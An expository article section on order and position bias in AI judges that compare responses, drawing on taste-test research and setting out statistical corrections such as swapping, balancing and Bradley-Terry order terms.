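Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 AI judges. The judges compared responses from about 40 models with a fixed baseline, in both orders. The questions came from the benchmarks MT-Bench, which covers general tasks such as writing and mathematics, and DevBench, which covers software development.

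Shi and colleagues report three measures. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its verdict after the swap. Repetition stability is the average share of repeated verdicts that agree with the most common one, when the order stays the same. Preference fairness gives the direction, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first slot to 1 for one that always picks the second. Its formula multiplies each kind of flip by its share of all flips and subtracts, but this simplifies:

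s × s/(f + s) − f × f/(f + s) = (s² − f²)/(f + s) = s − f

Preference fairness is therefore the net lean defined earlier, with the sign reversed. Together with position consistency, it lets us work out roughly how the flips divide:

| Judge | MT-Bench: same verdict | Flips to first | Flips to second | DevBench: same verdict | Flips to first | Flips to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 8% | 10% | 83% | 15% | 2% |
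| GPT-4o | 76% | 18% | 6% | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 8% | 10% | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 12% | 31% | 23% | 1% | 76% |

GPT-4 has almost no net lean on MT-Bench and a clear lean to the first slot on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also looks fair on MT-Bench, but on DevBench nearly all its flips go to the second slot. For both judges, the lean measured on one kind of task did not hold for the other.

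Shi and colleagues conclude that these effects are not random variation. The case is strong for GPT-4o, which gave practically the same verdicts on MT-Bench every time the order stayed fixed. Its flips still went in both directions, favoring the first response on some pairs and the second on others. The case is weaker for GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 0.94 for repetition stability on MT-Bench. With three repeats per pair, that score means one verdict differed from the other two on about 18 percent of pairs. Two verdicts in the same order would then differ on roughly 12 percent of pairs, close to half of its 25 percent flip rate.

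These judges are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer models can still be very sensitive to order. In April 2026, @LechMazur (2026) launched a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. The median model changed its pick when the order was reversed on 45 percent of decisive pairs (presumably those on which it named a winner both times). GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 66 percent, which is more than the 50 percent expected from random choices. The median rate of 45 percent, however, could in principle come mostly from noise.

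### Typed decision models

Typed decision models are a newer kind of judge. They take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight of them in October 2026 alongside seven conventional AI judges. Each judge saw 439 pairs of responses twice in one order and once in the other, with an instruction to ignore the order. The researchers then calculated what they call the excess, which is the share of verdicts that changed after the swap minus the share that changed on repetition.

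The excess, meaning the verdicts that changed after a swap beyond those that changed through noise, ranged from 8 to 24 per hundred for the typed decision models. For five conventional judges from 2026 it ranged from 1 to 6, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Lukassen and colleagues say that the position bias of conventional judges has almost disappeared. That is true on their pairs, but two of the newer judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5, still changed about 15 percent of verdicts after a swap. Around 9 points of that was noise, which the excess leaves out but which still affects a developer who collects only one verdict per pair.

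The typed models don't all favor the same slot. Moving a response to the second slot raised its share of verdicts by 17 to 19 points with Tev1 and lowered it by 14 to 17 points with Solar Decide. With Perplexity Decider, it made no difference on average, although swapping the order changed 8 more verdicts per hundred than chance would. The flips went both ways, as with GPT-4o, and here they cancelled out.

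A plain swap has a hidden flaw. The response that moves from the first slot to the second usually also changes its label from A to B, so a preference for a letter looks like a preference for a place. The random codes used in taste tests avoid this. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, separated the two by testing all four combinations of place and label. Three typed decision models judged 1,500 pairs each of jokes, helpful responses and summaries. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing a text:

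| Model | Task | First place rather than second | Label B rather than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Jokes | −2.3 | +3.9 |
| Jev | Helpfulness | −2.3 | −1.6 |
| Jev | Summaries | −6.1 | −0.5 |
| Clef Flash | Jokes | 0.0 | −8.6 |
| Clef Flash | Helpfulness | −0.1 | −4.7 |
| Clef Flash | Summaries | 0.0 | +8.2 |
| Perplexity Decider | Jokes | +4.6 | −1.5 |
| Perplexity Decider | Helpfulness | −4.4 | −0.4 |
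| Perplexity Decider | Summaries | −0.4 | −1.4 |

Jev is always biased toward the second position, while Perplexity Decider's position bias reverses between jokes and helpfulness. Clef Flash has almost no position bias but a strong bias toward one of the letter labels, and which letter depends on the task. Lukassen and colleagues had found that Clef Flash favored the second position by 12 to 14 points. Their swap couldn't separate the effects of position and label, so some or all of that bias may have been toward the letter B. However, the two studies used different texts and requests, and Agrawal and Mamidi didn't rerun the earlier pairs.

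### Why order matters more when the difference is small

Shi and colleagues found that order affects AI judges, like Mitchell's whiskey drinkers, more when the two items are close in quality. Position consistency was lowest when a model won about half its contests against the baseline, and it rose as the win rate moved towards 0 or 100 percent. The length of the question and responses had little effect on consistency.

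Part of this result follows from how they measured quality. They computed win rates from the same verdicts, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. A model whose pairs all flipped would therefore have a win rate of 50 percent and a quality gap of zero, however good its responses were. A fair test needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the flips.

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, came closer by changing the difficulty themselves. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In the easy version the models also saw a passage containing the answer, and in the harder version they did not. Two further tasks drew on human judgments: which of two long answers is more useful, and which of two Reddit replies changed the original poster's mind. The results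 for Gemma-3-12B, which almost always gave a valid answer, can be converted into the d' and c of the previous section:

| Task | Right when better item is first | Right when it is second | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with passage | 91.8% | 90.7% | 1.92 | −0.03 |
| Question without passage | 69.5% | 66.2% | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| More useful answer | 73.6% | 56.3% | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| More persuasive reply | 30.2% | 82.3% | 0.29 | 0.72 |

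The model's position bias was largest where it was worst at telling the items apart. With the Reddit replies, it chose the one shown first only 24 percent of the time. But difficulty may not be the only reason, because the two judging tasks also differ in kind from the factual questions.

Lukassen and colleagues offer a third kind of evidence, based on the probabilities that typed decision models output. Irrelevant changes to a prompt flipped 30 percent of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 percent of those above 0.9. These figures pool order swaps with most of the other manipulations the team tried, such as false claims about what most people prefer, so they show that close calls are easier to flip in general but don't isolate the effect of order.

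Small differences between the paired responses probably also explain much of the gap between this study and Mazur's benchmark. Lukassen and colleagues mostly used pairs in which one response was meant to be clearly better, whereas @LechMazur used two light edits of one story. The models and prompts also differed, and the benchmark's flip rate includes noise. But a developer whose pairs resemble the edited stories, perhaps because both responses come from the same model, shouldn't expect figures as low as those of Lukassen and colleagues.

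Tasters and models both rely more on order when they are unsure, but not necessarily for the same reason, since almost any choice model predicts this pattern. Suppose a judge adds a fixed bonus to whatever is in the first slot, corresponding to a c of −0.34. The first slot wins 63 percent of the time when the items are identical, 55 percent when d' is 2, and less than 52 percent when d' is 3. The bonus changes fewer verdicts as d' grows only because fewer of them are close. A taster's fading memory of whiskey and a quirk of a language model would both produce this curve.

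Under Day's stronger hypothesis, people start using cues they would otherwise ignore, so the bonus itself should grow as the items become more alike. The older taste studies, as Hunt summarises them, don't settle this. For AI judges, the factual questions allow a rough check, since the model and the answers stay the same and only the passage is removed. Gemma's c hardly moved, from −0.03 to −0.05, while Gemini 1.5's went from −0.07 to −0.22. A fixed bonus is enough to explain Gemma's result, but apparently not Gemini 1.5's.

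Hunt's own results also fit Day's hypothesis poorly. In the study, 62.6 percent of women preferred the first gum, compared with 58.1 percent of men. Hunt had expected women to show less order bias, because some studies had found that they were better at detecting and identifying tastes and smells. Either the women in this study found the gums no easier to tell apart than the men did, or something other than difficulty affected their order bias.

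### Competing explanations

Mitchell thought that people liked the second whiskey less because its taste added to a trace the first had left in the nervous system, making it more intense and so less pleasant. A whiskey served before both test samples would affect both in this way, so Mitchell took the second experiment as support. Hunt objects that the second test sample would then follow two whiskeys and ought to taste even worse, unless the extra whiskey adds no further unpleasantness. The gum data also fit Mitchell's explanation poorly. If the second sample always tasted more intense, people should have said that the second gum had the stronger flavour, but 56 percent said the first did. However, gum is very different from whiskey, and the gum chewers had a six-minute break.

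Other explanations concern the decision rather than the sense of taste. Day suggested that the first product benefits from being new. Hunt speculated that people may assume the experimenter favours the first product, and that teenagers may have shown less order bias on some questions because they are less committed to the first product. Hunt's study could not test any of these explanations because it measured correlates of order bias and did not manipulate possible causes.

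The explanations based on fading or adapting senses don't apply to AI judges. Most language models process text in one direction, which could produce an order effect, but that alone doesn't determine which position the judge will favor. The favored position varies between models, and between tasks for the same model.

A more specific possible cause is the text the models were trained on. All five models that Labruna and colleagues tested did better on the Reddit replies when the persuasive one came second, although most had favored the first slot on the useful answers. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from online debates that a later argument often rebuts or improves on an earlier one. They removed the original post from each example, so the two replies could easily look like successive turns in an argument. Telling the models that neither writer had seen the other's reply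 would be an easy test of this explanation, but Labruna and colleagues left that to future work.

The way a judge delivers its verdict may also matter. Clef and Perplexity Decider are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, which Lukassen and colleagues also tested as a conventional judge. The excess was 6 for Qwen, 8 for Perplexity Decider and 14 for Clef. Qwen writes a short explanation before it chooses, and the two typed models do not. They also differ from Qwen in fine-tuning, request format and how the program reads the verdict, and Lukassen and colleagues say their design can't separate these possible causes.

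## Correcting for order by balancing, swapping and modelling

A tester can correct for order effects in three ways. The first is to balance the orders over the whole test, so that each item comes first equally often. The second is to show every pair to the same judge in both orders. The third is to estimate how much an item gains from coming first and subtract it. Taste tests rely mainly on balancing because a taster normally judges a pair only once, but a developer testing an AI judge can use all three.

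### Balancing over a whole test

Balancing, as in ISO's test of two drinks, protects the total from order effects. It doesn't protect any single verdict.

Suppose an AI judge picks response A over response B 80 percent of the time when A comes first and 40 percent of the time when A comes second. Over many verdicts, with each order used equally often, A wins 60 percent, and the developer correctly concludes that the judge prefers A. But a developer who collects only one verdict, with A second, will probably record a win for B and train a model on it.

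Random order still helps with training. A reward model is trained on the responses and the label but not the slots, so order errors should act like noise. They do more harm when the slot is correlated with a feature of the response. If the new model's answers always come first, a judge that favours the first slot will also favour the new model's style, and the reward model can learn the same preference.

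Real data sets can be unbalanced in this way. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, report that in the MT-Bench comparisons claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b appeared first far more often than second. They estimate an average lean of 0.165 in log-odds towards the second slot and conclude that it is real, but their 95 percent interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The lean varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.337, so the imbalance probably helped claude-v1 with some judges and hurt it with others.

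Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *OSCAR* that order has to be balanced within each judge and each comparison, not just overall. A model could appear first and second equally often overall, yet come first in all its contests with one rival and second in all its contests with another, which would bias both comparisons.

### Showing each pair in both orders

Swapping achieves this balance exactly but requires a second call to the judge. If the judge picks the same response in both orders, the label doesn't depend on the slot. If it picks a different response the second time, the developer has one win for each response and must decide whether to record a tie, discard the pair or ask again.

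A developer who can read the judge's probabilities, and not only its verdicts, can average them across orders to distinguish narrow preferences from strong ones. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models compare political texts, for instance by asking which of two campaign advertisements was more negative. They prompted the models with different orderings, recorded the probability of each answer and averaged the results, which gave each pair a value between 0 and 1.

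### Estimating an order term

In 1977 Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model to include order. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, compare the order effect in taste tests to home advantage in sport. The strength of whichever item comes first is multiplied by a constant γ, so A beats B with probability γπ_A / (γπ_A + π_B) when A is first. Taking log-odds (logit, the natural logarithm of the odds) and writing b for the logarithm of γ gives

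A first: logit P(A wins) = s_A − s_B + b

A second: logit P(A wins) = s_A − s_B − b

The term b is the fixed bonus from the previous section, expressed in log-odds, and a positive value favours the first slot. The usual fitting method chooses the scores and b so that the expected number of wins equals the actual number for each item and for the first slot. Standard software has long supported this, including the package that *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (Firth, 2005) describes.

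The judge who picks A 80 percent of the time when it is first and 40 percent when it is second has odds on A of 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, or log-odds of 1.386 and −0.405. The model sets these equal to s_A − s_B + b and s_A − s_B − b. Half their sum gives s_A − s_B = 0.490, and half their difference gives b = 0.896. Without the order effect, the judge would pick A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.490)), or 62 percent, compared with 60 percent from averaging the two rates. Thurstone's model with a shifted criterion also gives 62 percent.

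A different account of the judge leads to a different answer. Suppose that on a share g of occasions the judge takes the first slot without weighing the responses, and otherwise picks A with probability q. Then

A first: g + (1 − g)q = 0.80

A second: (1 − g)q = 0.40

Subtracting gives g = 0.40, so q is 0.40 / 0.60, or 67 percent. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model of this general type, factorBT, which treats crowd workers' answers as a mixture of choices based on quality and choices based on some other feature.

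### Which data would tell the models apart

With one pair and two win rates, both models have two unknowns and fit perfectly. Identical pairs barely help, because the two models make almost the same prediction about them. Pairs with an obvious winner help a great deal. The table uses the values of b and g from the worked case and adds a response that would win 95 percent of the time if order had no effect:

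| | Order term | First-slot mixture |
|---|---|---|
| A's win rate without the order effect | 62% | 67% |
| First slot's share on an identical pair | 71% | 70% |
| Obviously better response, shown first | 98% | 97% |
| Obviously better response, shown second | 89% | 57% |

Under the mixture, the gap between the two orders is 40 points on every pair, because a judge who picks the first slot without looking does so however bad the response there is. Under the order term, the gap shrinks as the responses become more unequal. The order effect shrinks in both Mitchell's whiskey data and the verdicts Shi and colleagues collected, which counts against a mixture with a fixed g but doesn't rule out a judge who picks the first slot only when in doubt.

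*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) describes a judge who compares two noisy impressions, as in Thurstone's model, by subtracting the first from the second. The judge picks the first item if the difference is below a lower boundary, and the second if it is above an upper boundary. In between, the judge is undecided and has to guess if the test forces a choice. These guesses may be "first" more often than "second".

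Even if the boundaries lie symmetrically around zero, this model has three unknowns: the gap between the items, the width of the undecided zone and the share of guesses that go to the first slot. The two win rates of 80 and 40 percent aren't enough to determine all three. If every guess goes to the first slot, the judge is undecided 40 percent of the time, and the corrected win rate, meaning how often A's impression is the better one, is 62 percent. If 80 percent of guesses go to the first slot, the judge is undecided 67 percent of the time, and the corrected win rate is also 67 percent. As the share of first-slot guesses falls towards 75 percent, the corrected win rate approaches 100 percent.

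When every guess goes to the first slot, the verdict depends only on the upper boundary, so the judge behaves exactly like one who is never undecided but has a shifted criterion. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana warn that forced choices can't separate a biased decision from a biased guess, and they propose letting people answer "undecided". In their simulations, each with 2,000 sets of true values, the three-answer format gave more accurate estimates than forced choices, which located the two boundaries very poorly. In the example, the undecided answer would show directly whether the judge is in doubt 40 or 67 percent of the time.

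The shape of the response curve offers another test. *Stuck on a Plateau?* applies the indecision model to judgments of which of two signals came first, and reports that forced guessing produces a plateau in the curve where the signals are nearly simultaneous. A developer could plot the first slot's win rate against the difference in quality and look for a similar plateau. Human data don't always favour the indecision model, however. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compared it with a shifted criterion in 19 sets of perceptual judgments with significant decision biases. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the shifted criterion did better than the indecision model in 18 of the 19 sets, and better than a simpler version with symmetric boundaries in all 19.

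For most pairs, the choice between these models won't change which response wins. In the worked case, A is ahead on all three figures. The choice matters more to a developer who wants to record how strong a preference is.

### When the verdicts can reveal the order term

The order term b is useless if its effect can't be separated from quality in the data. Suppose a developer compares two new models with two old ones and always puts the new model's response first. Adding 0.5 to both new models' scores and subtracting 0.5 from b leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so more verdicts of the same kind would never show whether the new models are better or the judge favors the first response.

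Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove exactly when this problem arises. Each item is a point, and a line joins any two items that the judge has compared. The points must form one connected network for all the items to share one scale. Every loop in the network has a total, found by going round it from item to item, adding 1 whenever the item being left came first and subtracting 1 whenever it came second. In a connected network, the data determine b if and only if some loop has a total other than zero.

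The shortest loop with a nonzero total is a single pair shown in both orders, which gives 2. Going from a new model to an old one, to the other new one, to the other old one and back gives +1, −1, +1, −1, which add up to zero. Three models that are all compared with one another are enough to estimate b even if each pair appears in only one order, because three terms of +1 or −1 can't add up to zero. But the estimate of b then depends entirely on the assumption that all three models lie on a single scale. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A because of their content, this could show up in the fit as an order effect. Swapped pairs measure the order effect more directly.

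Training sets often contain no loops, because each response belongs to only one pair and the judge sees that pair once. If the order is random and the first response wins 60 percent of verdicts, the judge favors the first response, but the developer can't calculate b from that figure without assuming how unequal the pairs are. Having the judge compare a random sample of the pairs again in swapped order solves this problem.

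A single swapped pair is not enough if the judge's temperature is zero, because the win rate in each order is then practically 0 or 1, which makes both the log-odds and d' infinite. Butler and Whelan discuss this failure for the Bradley-Terry model in general. The ordinary model has no finite estimates if the items can be split into two groups such that one group won every contest between them.

The remedy is to pool over pairs. The order-term model makes flips to the first slot exp(2b) times as common as flips to the second, however unequal the two responses are. If f and s are the shares of pairs that flip each way, as in the previous section, then

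b = ½ ln(f / s)

GPT-4o chose the first slot in both orders on 18 percent of MT-Bench pairs and the second slot in both orders on 6 percent, which gives a b of 0.55. By this estimate, it would pick the first of two equally good responses 63 percent of the time. The formula treats the 6 percent as noise that outweighed the lean toward the first slot, but the repeated verdicts that Shi and colleagues collected suggest a real preference for the second slot on particular pairs. A single b for all pairs then describes the average lean but not how it varies between pairs.

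Cai and colleagues instead treat the models that wrote the responses as the items and pool their contests over many prompts. At temperature zero, a win rate of 80 percent then means that model A wins on 80 of 100 prompts when it comes first. Suppose A wins on only 40 of the same prompts when it comes second, and every flip favours the first slot. Then A wins both times on 40 prompts and loses both times on 20, and the verdict flips on the other 40. Discarding the flips leaves A with 40 wins out of 60, or 67 percent, which matches the mixture model's figure.

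### What the order term changed for 21 judges

To test their method, Cai and colleagues gathered over 410,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges, each of which saw every pair in both orders. The responses came from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, with 20, 6 and 5 competing models respectively. The fitted order terms varied widely in size across judges, with some favouring the first position and others the second, so a single correction for all judges would have been wrong for many of them.

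The researchers then took the five judges whose verdicts flipped most and discarded 95 percent of the swapped copies, leaving nearly every pair in one order. Scores from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which ignored order, became markedly worse at predicting human choices that the fit had not used. Fits with an order term for each judge remained stable, even when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose the first slot 90 percent of the time whatever it contained. These conditions are severe, and a developer who swaps every pair would avoid them.

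In simulations, where the true values are known, the typical error in b was 0.04 with 20,000 comparisons, compared with 0.68 for methods that assumed no order effect. To simulate the difficulty seen with GPT-4o, Cai and colleagues let the order effect vary from pair to pair while fitting only one b per judge. When this variation was large (a standard deviation of 1), the rank correlation between the estimated and true scores fell from 0.98 to 0.93. The method still did better than human labels alone (0.89) and better than a version with no order term.

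An AI judge can still disagree with people after the order effect is removed, so Cai and colleagues use a smaller set of human comparisons to adjust the corrected scores. On Chatbot Arena prompts in languages other than English, a statistical test rejected the judges' overall consensus as a guide to human preferences in every data split where the test could be run. A consensus fitted to those prompts alone passed every time.

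### Why averaging understates differences

Under the order-term model, averaging the two orders never reverses a preference. But the averaged win rate is always closer to 50 percent than the corrected rate, as with the 60 and 62 percent above, by an amount that varies between pairs. Cai and colleagues prove that averaged win rates generally don't fit any set of Bradley-Terry scores, even if the judge's underlying preferences fit perfectly.

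For example, suppose A leads B by 1 unit of log-odds, B leads C by 1, and b is 0.896 as before. After averaging, A beats B 69.8 percent of the time, and B beats C equally often. From these figures, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 84.2 percent of the time. The true average is 84.9 percent, so the error is trivial. The error is much larger for a judge that picks the first of two equal responses 95 percent of the time (a b of about 3) when the steps are 2 units. A beats B and B beats C 63 percent of the time each, and the model predicts 75 percent for A against C, but the true average is 87 percent.

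Liu and colleagues examine what this shrinkage does to estimates of how good each judge is. Some methods for combining judges give each one a sensitivity, a multiplier for how strongly its log-odds respond to differences in quality. It plays the role of d' for a judge on a shared scale. Let D be the first slot's win rate minus the second slot's when the responses are equally good. Averaging over both orders then multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity to small differences by about

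1 − D²

In the worked case, b is 0.896, so the first slot wins 71 percent of equal contests and the second wins 29 percent. This gives a D of 0.42 and a factor of 0.82. The average of 60 percent has log-odds of 0.405, which is 0.83 of the corrected 0.490. If a judge picks the first of two equal responses 90 percent of the time, D is 0.8 and the judge's apparent sensitivity is only 36 percent of what it would be without the order bias. A developer who screens judges by sensitivity could reject this one as unable to tell good responses from bad ones, when much of the problem is its preference for a slot.

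To test whether real judges follow the formula, Liu and colleagues estimated order effects and scores on one set of prompts and refitted the sensitivities on another. For the 15 of 18 judges with usable ratios, observed and predicted shrinkage matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99 between their logarithms. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the fit included position. Swapping and averaging left that judge with 54 percent of its adjusted sensitivity, but the median judge kept 93 percent, so averaging reduces sensitivity only slightly for many judges.

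An order term can't recover a preference that isn't present in the judge's verdicts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99 percent of verdicts on swapped pairs, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even after the adjustment for order.

Across four data sets with 65,208 verdicts, adding a position term to the model lowered the prediction error on new prompts, measured as log loss, by 14 to 23 percent. This mostly shows that position helps predict a judge's verdicts, which is different from identifying the better response. On MT-Bench, Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with human votes. Adding the position term moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, and the ranking of all six models then matched the human ranking. The error in predicting individual human votes fell much less, from 0.569 to 0.560. On three of the four data sets, the position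 term also changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity.

### Balancing a list of scores

Order can matter even when the judge sees only one response. A rubric lists possible scores with a description of each, and the judge picks the one that fits. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treat this as a multiple-choice question and test whether judges favour certain positions in the list. A single swap can't put each of five scores in every position, so they use ten orderings. Five start from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and move the first score to the end each time, and five do the same from 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, so each score appears twice in each position.

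A judge with no position bias would then choose each position 20 percent of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31 percent of the time and the first 12 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it 28 percent of the time and the last 17 percent, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each position about equally often. Changing only the order of the rubric changed which response ranked first on 15 to 41 percent of prompts.

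The researchers compared ten balanced orderings with ten random ones and with ten repeats of the usual order, across 12 combinations of six judges and two data sets with human ratings. Scores from balanced orderings matched the human ratings better than scores from the repeated order in 8 of the 12 combinations, mainly for the judges with strong leans. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083. But in 10 of the 12, balanced orderings were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Three orderings gave about two-thirds of the improvement, and five gave 85 percent.

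Part of the gain may come from averaging more varied answers rather than from cancelling order bias. The judges ran at temperature zero, so repeating one prompt ten times gives nearly the same answer each time, while changing the order gives partly different answers to average. Either way, a developer can shuffle the list a few times instead of constructing a balanced set of orderings.

### Biases that no reordering can remove

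It is tempting to treat a judge's taste for long or heavily formatted answers like its taste for the first slot, by adding another term to the model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this generally fails. Let x be 1 for an elaborate response and 0 for a plain one, and let c be the judge's bonus for elaboration. When A comes first, the model is

logit P(A wins) = s_A − s_B + c(x_A − x_B) + b

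Adding 1 to the score of every elaborate response and subtracting 1 from c leaves every comparison unchanged. A judge who unfairly favours elaborate answers therefore produces the same verdicts as one who fairly recognises that they are better. The order term doesn't have this problem because A can be first in one comparison and second in the next while its quality stays the same, whereas its elaboration never changes.

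In 48 pools of real verdicts, every value of c fit equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software will still return an estimate if the developer gives it a prior, a starting assumption about likely values, but that estimate reflects the assumption that elaboration and true quality are unrelated.

The assumption held in one test, where the researchers built answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some of them at random. When two answers had the same content, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate one. With the correction, the share of the five best answers that Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts identified rose from 50 to 82 percent. But when better answers also tend to be more elaborate, the correction removes some of the credit they earned for quality. In simulations, it began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed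 a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. It also worsened results on two existing benchmarks, SummEval and Nectar.

One option is to use a few labels that the developer trusts and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With at least ten trusted items, this check never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 simulated decisions, though the researchers say the true error rate could be as high as 6 percent. A second option is to write plain and elaborate versions of the same content. Quality then stays fixed while x changes, just as it does when swapping changes the slot, and c can be estimated from the verdicts.

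OSCAR can include a length term without contradicting the proof because OSCAR gives scores to models, and one model writes both long and short responses. Length therefore varies while the score stays fixed. The estimate is fair only if a model's longer responses are no better than its shorter ones.

Liu and colleagues found a similar limit for judges that favour responses from their own family of models. If all the judges and competing models belong to two families, the verdicts aren't enough to separate favouritism from quality. Two equally good models with impartial judges would produce the same results as two unequal models with judges whose biases exactly offset the difference in quality. Adding a judge from a third family makes it possible to distinguish these cases, provided that it doesn't favour one of the first two families over the other.

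## Identical pairs and the option of no preference

When a panel splits evenly between two drinks, half the people may strongly prefer each one, or most of them may have picked at random. Balancing the serving order doesn't distinguish these cases. Sensory scientists therefore include pairs of identical samples and let people answer "no preference". The 2025 edition of ASTM's standard allows that answer as an alternative to forced choice. A preference between identical samples has no basis in the product, so these pairs give a baseline for interpreting the answers on pairs of different products.

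### Why people prefer one of two identical chips

In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave over 2,000 consumers paired preference tests with samples that were as nearly identical as possible. After a preliminary experiment, they used potato chips and written answers. Only about 30 percent of people chose "no preference" when the answer sheet offered one such option, regardless of its position, but up to about 60 percent did when the sheet offered two or three.

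Some of the stated preferences may have been real. No two chips are exactly alike, and people may prefer the first sample, as Mitchell found with identical whiskeys. But neither explanation accounts for the effect of the extra options, since the chips stayed the same. Many of the preferences must have been so weak that changing the answer sheet removed them.

Someone given two coded samples and asked "which do you prefer?" can easily assume that the samples differ and that the tester wants a choice. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) measured their effect using identical pairs of chips, orange juice and cookies in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*. People either chose a favourite (or "no preference"), rated both samples on a 9-point liking scale, or rated them on a 6-point scale that mixed liking with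 willingness to buy. On identical pairs, a majority reported a false preference. The scales produced slightly fewer false preferences than the direct question, and the 6-point scale produced the fewest. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its fewer categories, which make two samples more likely to get the same rating.

The rate of "no preference" answers also varies between countries. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, had 96 Americans and 192 Japanese compare grapefruit juices. On identical pairs, 24 percent of the Americans and 9 percent of the Japanese answered "no preference". Neither group clearly favoured the first juice. Jeon and colleagues had also found fewer "no preference" answers among Koreans than among Americans, but when the sheet had two "no preference" options, the difference was significant only for Koreans who answered anonymously.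 A wish to please the tester does not easily explain this result, because anonymity should weaken that wish.

Testers can screen tasters by giving everyone an identical pair and keeping only those who answer "no preference". According to Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, this often leaves only 20 to 35 percent of the sample. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, lost fewer people when they asked about buying instead of liking. Xia and colleagues wrote unusual instructions and questions to reverse the demand characteristics, and kept 80 to 90 percent of their sample.

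The size of that change suggests that the test situation causes most false preferences. But instructions that make "no preference" the expected answer could also lead people to hide real preferences. To rule this out, a tester would have to give the same instructions with two products when people are known to like one more than the other.

Screening on a single identical pair can also select tasters by chance. If every taster had the same 30 percent chance of answering "no preference", those who passed would be no more reliable than those who failed. Some evidence suggests that individual answers are this unstable. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues tested 90 consumers on chips and fruit drinks in three formats and found that their preferences were inconsistent across formats. Some who answered "no preference" could tell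 the samples apart, so that answer doesn't always mean that a taster noticed no difference.

### A threshold for having a preference

A paired test with a "no preference" option is technically the same as what sensory scientists call the two-alternative choice protocol, or 2-AC. Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, describe how to fit a Thurstone model to it. The two samples evoke noisy impressions, a and b, as before. The taster now states a preference only if the impressions differ by more than a threshold, τ (tau):

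- prefers B if b − a is above τ
- prefers A if b − a is below −τ
- has no preference if b − a lies between −τ and τ

This is the indecision model from the previous section, with boundaries equally far from zero and an answer for people who are undecided. Measured in units of σ, the difference b − a has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, so

P(A) = Φ((−τ − d')/√2)

P(A) + P(none) = Φ((τ − d')/√2)

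Suppose 45 percent of people prefer B, 20 percent have no preference and 35 percent prefer A. The left-hand sides are then 0.35 and 0.55. Applying z and multiplying by √2 gives

−τ − d' = −0.545

τ − d' = 0.178

τ is half the difference between these two values, or 0.36, and d' is half their sum with the sign reversed, or 0.18. The formulas in the article's *R-companion* (2023) also give standard errors. With 100 tasters, the standard error of d' is 0.16 and the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.50, so the people may have no overall preference for B.

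With a τ of 0.36 and a d' of zero, the model predicts that 40 percent will prefer each sample and 20 percent will have no preference. Earlier researchers had reported exactly this split for identical samples, though Jeon and colleagues did not always find it. So the 20 percent who had no preference in the worked case are not evidence that the products differ. The only evidence of a difference is that 45 percent preferred one product and 35 percent preferred the other.

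The threshold τ depends on the test as well as the taster. On identical chips, a "no preference" share of 30 percent corresponds to a τ of 0.54, and a share of 60 percent to 1.19. With the grapefruit juices, τ is 0.43 for the Americans and 0.16 for the Japanese.

Fitting a threshold also avoids the bias that comes from discarding "no preference" answers or splitting them evenly. Suppose the true d' is 0.5 and τ is 1.19. The model predicts that 31 percent of answers will favor the better sample, 12 percent the other one, and 57 percent neither. Discarding the "no preference" answers overestimates d' at 0.86, while splitting them evenly underestimates it at 0.35.

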